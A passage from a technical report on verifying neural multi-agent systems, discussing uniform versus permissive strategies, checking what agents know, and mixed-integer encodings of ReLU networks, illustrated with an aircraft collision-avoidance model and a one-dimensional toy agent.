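- "The ownship's pilot can reach safety within two seconds and keep the aircraft more than 20 feet apart vertically until then" becomes ⟪own⟫(apart U^2 safe), where "apart" is a new proposition that is true if h > 20 or h < −20. Written out in full, this is safe ∨ (apart ∧ ⟪own⟫X(safe ∨ (apart ∧ ⟪own⟫X safe))).

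Akintunde and colleagues checked ⟪own⟫X^k safe and ⟦int⟧X^k safe in VCAS[2], for k from 1 to 5. If ⟪own⟫X^k safe is true, so is ⟦int⟧X^k safe. For a single second, ⟪own⟫X safe means that the ownship's pilot has an acceleration that ensures safety whatever the intruder's pilot chooses. The intruder's pilot therefore cannot prevent safety, which is what ⟦int⟧X safe means. For k seconds, the same argument applies at each second.

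The reverse does not hold. Suppose two aircraft are at the same altitude and each pilot must either climb or descend 60 feet. The aircraft end up 120 feet apart if the pilots choose opposite directions and at the same altitude otherwise. Whatever the intruder's pilot does, the opposite choice by the ownship's pilot leads to safety, so ⟦int⟧X safe is true. But the pilots choose at the same moment, and neither choice by the ownship's pilot is safe against both of the intruder's, so ⟪own⟫X safe is false.

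In VCAS[2] the two formulas cannot differ after one second. The aircraft can get more than 100 feet apart within one second only if they start in the band around h = 90, where the intruder is above. A lower acceleration by the ownship then always widens the gap, so the ownship's best choice does not depend on the intruder's. Over several seconds the ownship's best choice may depend on the intruder's, because both pilots' choices affect the later advisories.

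### What "can" means

The formula ⟪own⟫X^k safe requires less than the everyday claim that a pilot can reach safety. The everyday claim implies that the pilot knows what to do, or could at least follow a rule that works.

Akintunde and colleagues define an agent's strategy as a function from its local states to sets of actions that the protocol permits. The definition of ⟪Γ⟫X^k φ requires only that, in each global state, some action in the set works, so the agent can choose different actions in global states where its local state is the same. A strategy that returns every permitted action is therefore always at least as good as any other, and requiring strategies to depend on local states has no effect. The agent can effectively use information that its percepts do not carry.

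The one-dimensional agent, which is safe below 0.1 or above 1.9, shows the result at the two ends of its starting range. From x = 0.5, L leads to −0.5, which is safe, and R leads to 1.5, which is not. From x = 1.4, L leads to 0.4, which is not safe, and R leads to 2.4, which is. The network's percept is "near" in both cases. The formula ⟪a⟫X safe is true at every starting position because at least one of the two actions always leads to a safe position. But an agent that acts on its percept must choose the same action at every starting position, and neither action is safe from all of them.

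Even if the agent must use a uniform strategy, with one action for each local state, ⟪a⟫X safe is still true everywhere when each starting state may have its own strategy. He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems*, call this the objective reading. For example, "go left when near" succeeds from 0.5, and "go right when near" succeeds from 1.4. Under the subjective reading, the same strategy must succeed from every state that the agent considers possible, and ⟪a⟫X safe is false. The subjective reading is closer to the everyday meaning of "can".

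VCAS[2] has the same feature. The pilot's local state is the same throughout each four-foot starting band, so the pilot in the model cannot tell the altitudes in a band apart. If ⟪own⟫X^3 safe is true, a good first acceleration exists at every altitude in the band, but it may differ from one altitude to another.

### Splitting k steps into single steps

This permissive reading has a technical advantage. Akintunde and colleagues prove that ⟪Γ⟫X^k φ is equivalent to

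⟪Γ⟫X ⟪Γ⟫X … ⟪Γ⟫X φ, with k repetitions,

and that the same is true of ⟦Γ⟧X^k φ. Because the agents pick their actions afresh in every global state, an earlier choice places no restriction on a later one. A strategy for k steps is then no more and no less than a series of one-step strategies. A verifier therefore needs rules only for single steps, which it can apply repeatedly.

The equivalence can fail for uniform strategies. Suppose the one-dimensional agent starts at x = 0.2 instead, and "home" is true between 0.1 and 0.3. The agent can return to 0.2 by going left and then right, or right and then left. But 0.2 and the positions it passes through, −0.8 and 1.2, all look "near", so a uniform strategy must choose the same action both times, which takes the agent to −1.8 or 2.2. ⟪a⟫X^2 home is therefore false for uniform strategies. In ⟪a⟫X ⟪a⟫X home, the second operator lets the agent adopt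 a new strategy after the first step. This formula is true under the objective reading, because "go left when near" takes the agent to −0.8 and "go right when near" then takes it back to 0.2, where "home" is true.

A clock in the agent's private state would solve this problem, because local states at different steps would always differ and a uniform strategy could prescribe L at the first step and R at the second. But a clock would not help the agent distinguish x = 0.5 from x = 1.4 at the start.

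### The case for each reading

The main argument for non-uniform strategies is that checking them takes less computation. In *Model Checking Knowledge, Strategies, and Games in Multi-Agent Systems*, Lomuscio and Raimondi (2006) check uniform strategies one at a time. Fixing a uniform strategy leaves each agent in the group with one permitted action in each local state, and an ordinary model checker can then evaluate the formula on the resulting system. An agent with two actions in each of 20 local states has 2^20 uniform strategies, about a million, and in the worst case the program has to try them all. The problem is worse when local states contain real numbers, because there may then be infinitely many local states.

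He and colleagues compare the two problems for finite systems specified by short descriptions. Checking formulas of alternating-time temporal logic is complete for exponential time if agents see everything. With uniform memoryless strategies, it is complete for P^NEXP, a class that includes all problems solvable in exponential time and is probably larger. These results concern properties without a time limit, so they do not transfer directly to bATL*, but they suggest that uniformity makes the problem harder.

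The subjective reading also complicates the search for a violation. Under the permissive reading, a solver can refute ⟪own⟫X^k safe by finding one starting state from which the ownship's pilot has no good choices. Under the subjective reading, one strategy has to work for a whole set of starting states, so the solver has to show that every strategy fails from at least one of them, which may be a different state for each strategy.

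The permissive reading also follows existing practice. Akintunde and colleagues took their definition of strategies from MCMAS, the model checker for programmed agents. *Synthesis and Verification of Uniform Strategies* notes that the standard version of MCMAS accepts models in which agents have incomplete information but evaluates strategies that the agents may be unable to carry out. Since Lomuscio and Raimondi's version, MCMAS has let users choose either reading with a command-line option.

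Lomuscio and Raimondi describe the difference as one between what agents can "bring about", perhaps by guessing, and what they can "enforce". In one of their examples, the cartoon character RoadRunner runs into one of two tunnels, and Coyote must block one of the exits without knowing which tunnel RoadRunner took. The formula ⟪Coyote⟫X catch is true under the permissive reading, because blocking one of the exits would work. It is false for uniform strategies, which require Coyote to block the same exit whichever tunnel RoadRunner took. Coyote needs to know whether a uniform strategy exists before relying on the plan. But Lomuscio and Raimondi point out that RoadRunner would be more prudent to use the permissive reading, because Coyote might guess correctly.

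It is cautious to overestimate an opponent's abilities, but not one's own. The formula ⟪own⟫X^k safe is permissive about the ownship, the aircraft whose safety is in question, so it can overestimate what that aircraft can do. To certify that a pilot or a program can avoid a collision using the information available to it, engineers need a uniform strategy. For a group, the permissive reading also lets each member respond to things that only other members observe, as if they communicated instantly and without error.

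### Which results carry over

The permissive reading allows every uniform strategy, so it gives an upper bound on ability. If a group cannot bring about φ using all the information in the global state, it cannot do so using only its local states, even with memory. A proof of inability under the permissive reading therefore also holds for uniform strategies, but a proof of ability may not.

| Formula | Result | Consequence for pilots who act on their local states |
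|---|---|---|
| ⟪own⟫X^k safe | true | A good choice always exists, but the ownship's pilot may be unable to identify it |
| ⟪own⟫X^k safe | false | From at least one start, the ownship's pilot cannot ensure safety |
| ⟦int⟧X^k safe | true | The intruder's pilot cannot force the aircraft into an unsafe state |
| ⟦int⟧X^k safe | false | From at least one start, an intruder with full information could force an unsafe state, but the actual pilot may be unable to |

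Proving that the ownship's pilot cannot ensure safety from any start in a band requires verifying ⟦own⟧X^k unsafe, where "unsafe" means that h is between −100 and 100. Formulas that nest ⟪Γ⟫ and ⟦Γ⟧ inside each other need separate analysis, because the permissive reading may make one part easier to satisfy and another part harder.

A proof of ability can still be a useful first step, because it shows that a uniform strategy may exist. An engineer can then propose a rule, such as "always use the larger of the two permitted accelerations", build it into the ownship's protocol and verify AX^k safe for the modified system. If the check succeeds, the pilot can ensure safety by following the rule, using only the local state. If the check fails, it rules out only that rule. In the one-dimensional example, "go left when near" fails from 1.4 and "go right when near" fails from 0.5. These are the only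 two rules that matter for the first step, so together the checks prove that no uniform strategy works from every start.

### Uniformity in work on programmed agents

Recent research on strategic ability in finite systems of programmed agents mostly requires strategies to depend on what agents observe. Uniform memoryless strategies are a standard choice for agents with incomplete information, according to He and colleagues. *I Would If I Could* (2026), which studies how agents' abilities change when their available actions change, also uses them. According to that paper, the usual algorithm guesses a uniform strategy, removes all transitions the strategy never uses and checks that the property holds on every remaining path.

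*Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (2025) defines strategies as functions from local states to sets of actions, as bATL* does, but counts any run that stays within the sets as a possible outcome. A strategy therefore has to work whichever of its actions occurs. So bATL* is permissive because it lets the agent pick the best action in each global state, not because it uses sets.

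Memory gives agents more options, but they can still use only information they have received. In *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2026) allow strategies that depend on an agent's observations and a limited memory. They represent the memory as a small automaton and prove that this is strictly more general than remembering a fixed number of recent states. Limiting memory matters because, as they note, checking strategic ability is undecidable in general if agents have incomplete information and remember everything.

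In *ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025), unlike in some other recent tools, every agent sees and remembers everything, because a strategy maps the full history of global states to an action. This lets the tool handle all of ATL*, including properties without a time limit.

*A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026) limits how complicated a strategy may be. It uses "natural strategies", which are short lists of rules such as "if this condition holds, take this action", and the agent follows the first rule that applies. A language model proposes a strategy, and a model checker accepts it only if it works against everything the other agents might do. This procedure reached the correct outcome on 92% of 4,211 benchmark problems. But the conditions may refer to any basic proposition, including ones the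 agent cannot observe, so the agent may be unable to follow even a short rule.

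## Stating and checking what agents know

An agent can follow the rule "go left when the path is blocked" only if it can tell when the path is blocked. The knowledge operator Kₐ expresses what agent a knows. Kₐφ is true in a global state if φ is true in every reachable global state in which a has the same local state. In a neural interpreted system, the percept is part of the local state, so the perception network helps determine which global states the agent can tell apart and therefore what it can know.

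For knowledge, the model has to be restricted to reachable states, as in Lomuscio and Penczek's definition. Akintunde and colleagues let the set of global states contain every combination of local states and environment states, including ones that never occur, such as the percept "far" at position 0. This makes no difference to their own formulas, which only concern states that follow from an initial state. But if the unreachable states counted as look-alikes, every percept would be compatible with every position, and no percept would carry information.

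### What "near" tells an agent

The one-dimensional agent, which starts between 0.5 and 1.4, perceives "near" exactly when x < 1.5, so it then knows that x < 1.5. Even at x = 0.6, it does not know that x ≤ 1, because it would also perceive "near" at x = 1.2. If the designer redefined "near" as an output of exactly 0, the agent would know that x ≤ 1 whenever it perceived "near", even though its surroundings had not changed.

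What the agent knows also depends on its starting range and how it moves. The agent can never be at 1.45, since it starts at 1.4 or less and moves in whole units. It therefore also knows from "near" that x ≤ 1.4, which does not follow from the network alone. Under the definition, the agent knows everything that someone with the full model could infer from its local state. *An SMT-based Approach to the Verification of Knowledge-Based Programs* (Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues, 2024) treats this as an explicit choice for programs that reason about knowledge, because a thread that knows the program's text can deduce more from the values it sees than one that does not.

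This agent is safe when x < 0.1 or x > 1.9, but it never knows that it is safe, because it can observe both "near" and "far" in unsafe states. For example, 1.2 is "near" and 1.6 is "far", and both are unsafe. At 2.2 the agent is therefore safe without knowing it. At the start it knows that it can make itself safe in the next step (⟪a⟫X safe), but it does not know that L works or that R works, so it has no uniform strategy that succeeds from every start.

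### Clocks and recall

After two steps, the agent perceives "far" only at positions between 2.5 and 3.4, which are safe. An agent with a step counter in its private state would therefore know that it is safe if it perceived "far" after two steps. Without the counter, it cannot rule out position 1.6, which it can reach after one step and where it also perceives "far".

Look-alikes from other times also make the problem undecidable, even for formulas with no temporal operator. The proof and the encodings below are original to this report and follow from the published definitions. Suppose an agent has only one local state. Every reachable state is then a look-alike, so the agent knows φ exactly when φ is true in every reachable state. In the neural system that imitates a Turing machine, the agent's network can output a constant, which leaves the agent with a single local state. At the start,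 this agent knows that the machine has not halted if and only if the machine never halts, so deciding whether the agent knows this would solve the halting problem.

A step counter solves the problem for a fixed number of steps k, because the agent can then confuse only states reached in exactly k steps. *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (2025), which uses the model checker MCK, works with this "clock" version of knowledge. An agent with perfect recall knows more. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (2025) says that such an agent knows φ if φ is true after every history with the same length and the same observations. Suppose an agent moves along a line and has taken two steps. If it has only a clock and the current percept "near", its position x may be between −1.5 and −0.6 or between 0.5 and 1.4. If it remembers "near, far, near",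 it must have gone right and come back, so it knows that x ≥ 0.5.

### Checking knowledge with two runs

We assume from here on that agents have a step counter. The property "after k steps, a knows p" fails exactly when two runs of k steps end in the same local state for a and p is false at the end of the second. A MILP can represent one run exactly, so it can also represent two, using two copies of all the variables and constraints. Further constraints require a's two final local states to be equal and p to be false at the end of the second run. If the program is infeasible, the property holds.

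Checking this property does not require the second copy. Every state is its own look-alike, so if p is false at the end of some run, that run can serve as both copies. "After k steps, a always knows p" therefore holds exactly when p is always true after k steps. The same is true if the property has a condition that depends only on a's local state. For example, "whenever the advisory is 'clear of conflict', the pilot knows that the aircraft are safe" is equivalent to "whenever the advisory is 'clear of conflict', the aircraft are safe".

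It takes two runs to show a violation when the condition concerns something outside the agent's local state. For example, two flights violate "whenever the aircraft are safe after k seconds, the ownship's pilot knows it" if they end with the same climb rate and advisory for the ownship but only one is safe.

For example, suppose that "clear of conflict" permits accelerations of 3 and −3 ft/s², and that the intruder starts 89 feet above the ownship in VCAS[2]. The ownship's pilot accelerates downwards, which gives a climb rate of −8 ft/s. After one second, the aircraft are 102 feet apart if the intruder's pilot accelerates upwards, which is safe, and 99 feet apart if the intruder's pilot accelerates downwards, which is unsafe. The ownship's network receives (102, −8, 8, 24) in the first case and (99, −8, 2, 24) in the second. If it issues the same advisory in both, the ownship's pilot does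 not know in the first case that the aircraft are safe.

Even if the network separates these two flights, the property will almost certainly fail for another pair, because the network would have to switch advisories at exactly 100 feet to satisfy it. A property that leaves a margin is more useful, for example "whenever the aircraft are at least 150 feet apart, the pilot knows that they are more than 100 feet apart".

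Checking knowledge takes more network computations than checking safety. Whether the aircraft are safe after three seconds depends on the advisories that both pilots receive after the first and second seconds. If the sequence of advisories is fixed, the safety check needs four networks with 1,260 ReLU nodes in total. Knowledge also depends on the ownship's final advisory, which adds a fifth network for each flight. The knowledge check involves two flights, so the program needs ten networks with 3,150 nodes.

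Verifiers of single networks already use the same construction. Properties that compare several executions, such as monotonicity, are called hyperproperties. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) shows how existing verifiers can handle hyperproperties of networks. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) combines two copies of a network into a "product network" and encodes it with piecewise-linear constraints. Both papers compare two inputs to one network, but checking what an agent knows in a closed loop requires comparing two whole runs.

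The encoding extends to formulas that combine knowledge with ability. The formula ⟪own⟫X^k K_own safe means that the ownship's pilot can bring about a state in which the pilot knows the aircraft are safe. If no K is negated, each K only adds runs to the search for a violation, and the search still fits in one MILP. Perfect recall requires percepts and private states to be equal at every step instead of only the last, but it needs no extra runs.

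Some kinds of group knowledge are harder to check than others. Checking that everyone in the group knows p takes one extra run for each member. Checking distributed knowledge, what the members could work out by pooling their information, takes one extra run that matches the first for all members at once. Common knowledge is harder to check. He and colleagues use a definition that requires p to hold in look-alikes of look-alikes, and so on without limit, so no fixed number of runs is enough in general.

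### Why "never knows" is harder

Some specifications require that an agent not know something, for instance that an outside observer must not learn a vehicle's location. The property "after k steps, a never knows p" fails if there is a run after which p is true in every look-alike. A MILP can only test whether suitable values exist, so it cannot directly express "every look-alike". The encoding for bATL* handles "whatever the others do" by listing the other agents' actions, which are finite in number. Look-alikes cannot always be listed this way, because they may come from a continuous range of starting states.

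The difficulty disappears if the agent has finitely many possible local states. For each one, solving a MILP shows whether some run ends there with p false. If such a run exists for every local state that can occur, the agent never knows p. The one-dimensional agent has only two local states to check when the clock is fixed. The experiments on VCAS[2] start from a single climb rate. After one second the ownship has at most two climb rates and nine advisories, so it has at most 18 local states. Starting from a range of climb rates would give infinitely many.

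Even then the question is decidable for a fixed k. It becomes a formula of linear real arithmetic with a "there exists" followed by a "for all", and quantifier elimination can settle it by rewriting the formula without the quantifiers. But the procedure may have to consider every combination of active and inactive nodes, which is infeasible for networks of this size.

One remedy that needs less computation is to construct the look-alikes by a rule. *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (2022) does this for programs with infinitely many states, replacing "there exists a second run" with an explicit strategy for constructing it. For a neural system, an engineer could propose a piecewise-linear rule that turns each run into a look-alike in which p is false. A MILP solver can then search for a run on which the rule fails. If no such run exists, the agent never knows p. Otherwise,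 another rule may still work.

Another remedy is to replace the system with a finite approximation. *On Approximate Opacity of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yin and Zamani, 2019) does this for opacity. A system is opaque if an intruder who observes its outputs can never be sure that it is in a secret state. The paper shows how to construct a finite model whose opacity implies that of the original system, with some loss of precision. Checking opacity is PSPACE-hard even for finite models. The construction requires a form of stability, under which two runs with the same inputs converge. *Secure-by-Construction Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022), a survey, calls this assumption rather restrictive for many practical systems. The aircraft's motion does not satisfy it, because two encounters that differ by one foot of relative altitude will still differ by one foot if the pilots choose the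 same accelerations.

### Percepts that are real numbers

So far the percepts have been labels such as "near". Suppose instead the one-dimensional agent stores the network's output y. At x = 1.2 the output is 0.2, and no other position produces this number. The agent therefore knows its exact position and can distinguish 1.2 from 1.2000001, which is implausible for any real sensor.

Yin and Zamani avoid this by treating two outputs as indistinguishable if they differ by at most a tolerance δ. In the two-run MILP, the equality y = y′ becomes −δ ≤ y − y′ ≤ δ, which adds almost no work. The drawback is that indistinguishability is no longer transitive. With δ = 0.05, the agent cannot distinguish 1.20 from 1.24 or 1.24 from 1.28, but it can distinguish 1.20 from 1.28.

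This breaks an axiom of the standard logic of knowledge that Lomuscio and Penczek present, namely that agents know what they know. At 1.20 the agent knows that x ≤ 1.25, because its look-alikes lie between 1.15 and 1.25. But one of those look-alikes is 1.24, where the agent does not know this because the look-alikes extend to 1.29. So at 1.20 the agent does not know that it knows that x ≤ 1.25. Formulas with a single K still have a clear meaning, but formulas with nested Ks need careful interpretation.

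Rounding the output to the nearest 0.1 restores transitivity but requires an integer variable in each run. It also puts the boundaries in arbitrary places, so the agent can distinguish 1.249 from 1.251 but not 1.251 from 1.349.

A third option is to make the error part of the model. The percept becomes y + e, where e is an unknown error between −0.05 and 0.05, and look-alikes again need exactly equal percepts. A NIS allows the environment only finitely many actions, so it cannot choose a continuous error at each step. But its initial state may consist of real numbers, so that state can contain the errors for all k steps. This keeps the standard axioms and adds only one continuous variable per step in each run. It seems the best choice when the size of the sensor's error is known.

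A larger tolerance δ creates more look-alikes and makes knowledge harder to attain. To be cautious, an engineer should therefore overestimate a pilot's tolerance when certifying that the pilot knows something, and underestimate an intruder's when certifying that the intruder never learns a secret. For the intruder, setting δ to 0 is the safest choice, although a solver cannot enforce it perfectly. The solver that Akintunde and colleagues use accepts constraint violations of up to 10⁻⁶.

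### What existing tools can check

The main papers on neural multi-agent systems do not check knowledge. bATL* has no knowledge operator. Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, in *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems (Extended Abstract)*, use a bounded fragment of CTL. Hosseini and colleagues check linear temporal logic formulas about the environment's state, and note that adding the agents' hidden states would be trivial. The formulas would still not express knowledge, because linear temporal logic evaluates each run separately and knowledge depends on comparing runs. Kouvaros describes methods for checking knowledge in systems of programmed agents, but the methods described for neural agents check only bounded temporal and strategic properties. A limited search found no published check of a knowledge property on a system with neural components.

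Such tools exist for programmed agents, but MCK, like MCMAS, handles only systems with finitely many states. van der Meyden (2016), in *Optimizing Epistemic Model Checking using Conditional Independence*, made MCK up to four orders of magnitude faster on some examples by first removing variables that cannot affect the formula. The method works on Boolean variables. Applying such a tool to the aircraft would require dividing the altitudes and climb rates into cells, and the answer would apply to those cells rather than to exact values.

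Methods for checking what programs know are closer to what is needed for neural systems, because they allow variables with infinitely many values. *A Novel Symbolic Approach to Verifying Epistemic Properties of Programs* (Gorogiannis, Raimondi and Boureanu, 2017) reduced this checking to the satisfiability of logical formulas, which SMT solvers can handle. These solvers, of which Reluplex is a specialised example, combine logical case analysis with arithmetic. *Program Semantics and a Verification Technique for Knowledge-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to several agents who reason about each other's knowledge. It labels each variable as visible or hidden for each agent, so that "agent a knows φ" becomes "for all values of the variables hidden from a, if the state is possible, φ is true".

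Their results on the dining cryptographers suggest that ignorance is much harder to check than knowledge. One formula states that a cryptographer knows that the combined announcements reveal whether any of them paid. With 200 cryptographers, the solver Z3 proved it in 1.27 seconds. Another states that a cryptographer who did not pay either knows that no cryptographer paid or does not know which one did. Checking this formula took 31 seconds with 50 cryptographers and exceeded the ten-minute limit with 100. The second formula is longer, and it also contains "does not know", so the solver has to reason about all values of the hidden variables instead of searching for a single counterexample.

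In this approach, the program could be an unrolled closed loop in which the agent's private state and percept are visible and everything else, including the networks' nodes, is hidden. The cryptographers example has only Boolean variables, about a hundred for 50 cryptographers, whereas each VCAS[2] network would add 315 real-valued variables.

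## Turning the question into a mixed-integer program

A MILP solver can search for a starting state from which a property fails, but it cannot directly confirm that the property holds from every starting state. Akintunde and colleagues' procedure for bATL* relies on such a search and has six steps.

1. Negate the property.
2. Push the negation inwards until it applies only to basic propositions.
3. Write constraints that link a state to the next state for one fixed choice of actions.
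4. Combine copies of these constraints as the operators in the negated property require.
5. Add the constraints that define the starting states.
6. Ask the solver whether the resulting program is feasible.

If the program is infeasible, the property holds. Otherwise, the solver's values for the first state give a starting state from which the property fails.

For ⟪own⟫X^3 safe, the first two steps use the duality of the operators. The ownship's pilot cannot ensure safety in one step exactly when, for each of the pilot's choices, the intruder's pilot has a reply that leads to an unsafe state:

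¬⟪own⟫X safe = ⟦own⟧X unsafe.

Splitting the three seconds into single steps and applying this rule to each gives ⟦own⟧X ⟦own⟧X ⟦own⟧X unsafe. The solver looks for a starting state in which this formula is true. The intruder's action may depend on a choice that the ownship's pilot is making at the same moment, although no real pilot could react that way. This dependence is allowed because the formula means that every choice by the ownship can lead to an unsafe state, possibly through a different intruder action for each choice.

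A solution therefore describes more than one flight. The ownship has two choices each second, and the solution contains a reply to every sequence of choices, so three seconds require 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 transitions. For AX^3 safe, a solution is a single flight of three transitions, which an engineer can replay in a simulator.

### Constraints for one ReLU node

Suppose a node's weighted sum is z, its output is r = ReLU(z), and z always lies between a lower bound l < 0 and an upper bound u > 0. In their one-aircraft study, Akintunde and colleagues represent the node with a binary variable δ and four constraints:

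r ≥ 0
r ≥ z
r ≤ uδ
r ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

If δ = 1, the fourth constraint becomes r ≤ z. Together with the second, it gives r = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0, so the node is active. The third constraint becomes r ≤ u, which is true anyway. If δ = 0, the third constraint becomes r ≤ 0. Together with the first, it gives r = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0, so the node is inactive. The fourth becomes r ≤ z − l, which is true anyway because z is at least l.

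This technique is called the big-M method, after the large constants (here u and −l) that switch off a constraint when it should not apply. If the constants are too small, the program can exclude valid inputs. For example, if z can reach 3 but the modeller sets u = 1, an input with z = 3 would need r ≥ 3 and r ≤ 1, which no r satisfies. The solver might then report a property as proved although the excluded input violates it.

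Constants that are too large are safe but slow the solver down. Solvers usually begin by letting δ take any value between 0 and 1, because a program without whole-number variables is much easier to solve. At z = 0 the true output is 0, but with a fractional δ the four constraints allow any r up to −ul/(u − l). That limit is 0.5 for bounds of −1 and 1, and 50 for bounds of −100 and 100. With loose bounds, the relaxed program allows many outputs that the network cannot produce, and the solver has to split the problem into more cases to exclude them.

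Bounds can also remove the binary variable. If l ≥ 0, the node is always active and the single equation r = z replaces the four constraints. If u ≤ 0, the node is always inactive and r = 0. Only a node with l < 0 < u still needs its binary variable. The difficulty of the search therefore depends more on how many of the 315 nodes in a VCAS[2] network can switch within the given range of inputs than on the total number of nodes. Fewer nodes can switch over a four-foot band of altitudes with fixed climb rates than over the full range of encounters.

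Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to compute the bounds. It combines the smallest and largest values of each node, ignoring how the nodes' values depend on each other. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, two nodes output x and x + 1, and a node in the next layer has the sum x − (x + 1) + 0.5. This sum is always −0.5, so the node is inactive. Interval arithmetic combines the ranges 0 to 1 and 1 to 2 into bounds of −1.5 and 0.5, which don't show whether the node is active. A symbolic method keeps the expressions in x and simplifies the sum to −0.5. Akintunde and colleagues use a symbolic method for the networks in the one-aircraft study and interval arithmetic for the other variables.

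### From scores to an advisory

A VCAS[2] network outputs nine scores, s₁ to s₉, and the percept is the advisory with the highest one. Akintunde and colleagues do not write out constraints for this step, but their general pattern for alternatives supplies them. Each advisory i gets a binary variable δᵢ, with

δ₁ + … + δ₉ = 1
if δᵢ = 1, then sᵢ ≥ sⱼ for every other advisory j.

The first line selects exactly one advisory, and the second ensures that no other advisory has a higher score. The second line stands for 9 × 8 = 72 conditions, which many solvers accept directly as "indicator constraints". In big-M form, each condition becomes sⱼ − sᵢ ≤ M(1 − δᵢ), where M is an upper bound on sⱼ − sᵢ. Bounds on the scores can also fix some of the variables. If the score for "climb" is at most 0.2 and the score for "clear of conflict" is at least 0.5, the variable for "climb" must be 0.

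The same binary variables determine what the pilot may do next. If cᵢ is the first of the two accelerations that advisory i permits, the pilot's first option is

c₁δ₁ + … + c₉δ₉,

which is linear because the cᵢ are constants. The second option has its own constants. Another binary variable represents whether the climb rate already complies, in which case the acceleration is 0. The equations for altitude and climb rate are linear and need no binary variables.

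The previous advisory determines which network an aircraft uses. The first perception always follows "clear of conflict", so it needs only one network per aircraft. Later perceptions may need all nine networks, which have 2,835 ReLU nodes in total, unless the bounds rule out some advisories or the verifier treats each advisory in a separate program.

When two advisories have equal scores, the constraints above allow either one, whereas the real program always picks the same one. This happens because a MILP can only describe sets that include their boundaries, so it cannot represent a function that jumps, as the choice of advisory does at a tie. ReLUs don't have this problem, because their two pieces agree at z = 0. The extra advisory cannot invalidate a proof, because the constraints still allow the one that the real program picks. But a violation that the solver reports at an exact tie may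 be spurious, so an engineer should check it by running the original program from that starting state.

### Strict and non-strict inequalities

The limitation to sets that include their boundaries is also why specifications use only < and >, whose negations (≥ and ≤) include the boundary. Kouvaros and colleagues leave negation out of their language for a related reason. They use VENMAS, the Imperial group's tool for neural interpreted systems, which does not support negation because negation could make verification incomplete.

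If a designer needs the requirement e ≥ c, Akintunde and colleagues suggest replacing it with e > c − ε, where ε is a small positive number. The new requirement is weaker, so the verifier can prove it even though e sometimes falls between c − ε and c. This makes the check unsound for the original requirement, although they describe the drawback as a loss of completeness. The stricter replacement e > c avoids this problem. Every proof of it also proves e ≥ c, and its only drawback is that the check may fail because e equals c exactly.

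This matters when showing that, for every start in a band, the ownship's pilot cannot ensure safety, which requires verifying ⟦own⟧X^k unsafe. In VCAS[2], "unsafe" includes gaps of exactly 100 feet, so its inequalities are non-strict. An engineer can instead verify the formula with the strict inequalities −100 < h < 100, and if this succeeds, the original formula also holds.

### The procedure on the one-dimensional agent

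The agent on a line, which starts between 0.5 and 1.4 and is safe below 0.1 or above 1.9, is small enough to work through by hand. The property is ⟪a⟫X safe, with L and R both permitted. Its negation, ⟦a⟧X unsafe, requires both actions to fail, so the program contains both resulting positions:

0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1.4
0.1 ≤ x − 1 ≤ 1.9
0.1 ≤ x + 1 ≤ 1.9.

The second line requires x to be between 1.1 and 2.9, and the third requires x to be between −0.9 and 0.9. No number satisfies both, so the program is infeasible, which proves the property. The contradiction doesn't depend on the starting range, so one of the two actions works from every position on the line. It doesn't depend on the network either, because the protocol permits both actions for every percept and "safe" depends only on the position.

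Now suppose that the protocol permits only L when the percept is "near" and only R when it is "far", and that the network also computes the percept at the start. The network's two nodes have the sums x − 1 and x − 2. Over the starting range, the first sum lies between −0.5 and 0.4, so that node remains undecided. The second lies between −1.5 and −0.6, so that node is always inactive and outputs 0. The network's output is therefore r, the output of the first node, with the constraints

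r ≥ 0
r ≥ x − 1
r ≤ 0.4δ
r ≤ x − 1 + 0.5(1 − δ).

Since r is at most 0.4, it never reaches the 0.5 threshold for "far". The bounds are therefore enough to show that the percept is "near" and the action is L, even though one node remains undecided. A violation then requires 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1.4 and 0.1 ≤ x − 1 ≤ 1.9, and both hold for every x from 1.1 to 1.4. The solver might return x = 1.2 with δ = 1 and r = 0.2. From there the agent moves to 0.2, which is unsafe, so the property fails for this protocol.

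### Choices and replies

With several agents, the program has to distinguish the group's choices from everyone else's. Suppose the group Γ has m joint actions and the remaining agents, including the environment, have n. Let Cᵢⱼ(g, g′) be the constraints that hold exactly when Γ's i-th joint action and the others' j-th lead from g to g′. These constraints encode the new percepts, and therefore the networks.

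The monolithic encoding puts the whole negated property into one program. To make ⟪Γ⟫Xφ true in g, it needs one action of Γ that works against every reply:

δ₁ + … + δₘ = 1
if δᵢ = 1, then Cᵢⱼ(g, gⱼ) for every reply j
φ is true in each of g₁, …, gₙ.

To make ⟦Γ⟧Xφ true, it needs a suitable reply to every action of Γ. For each action i, the constraints are

δᵢ₁ + … + δᵢₙ = 1
if δᵢⱼ = 1, then Cᵢⱼ(g, gᵢ)
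φ is true in gᵢ.

If φ contains further operators, the verifier applies the rules again to each new state, with new variables.

The compositional encoding removes the binary variables that select actions and replies and creates a separate program for each combination of their values. The negated property can be true if and only if at least one of these programs is feasible.

| Part of the negated property | Monolithic encoding | Compositional encoding |
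|---|---|---|
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | constraints for both | one program for each pairing of a program for φ₁ with one for φ₂ |
| φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | a binary variable selects one | the programs for φ₁ and the programs for φ₂, all kept separate |
| ⟪Γ⟫Xφ | binary variables select Γ's action | separate programs for each action of Γ, each containing all the replies |
| ⟦Γ⟧Xφ | binary variables select a reply to each action of Γ | separate programs for each way of assigning replies to Γ's actions |

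The example of two aircraft at the same altitude, whose pilots must each climb or descend 60 feet, shows the difference between the two operators. Let h₁ be the intruder's relative altitude if the ownship climbs and h₂ its relative altitude if the ownship descends. To check ⟪own⟫X safe, the monolithic program for ⟦own⟧X unsafe is

h = 0
δ₁₁ + δ₁₂ = 1
δ₂₁ + δ₂₂ = 1
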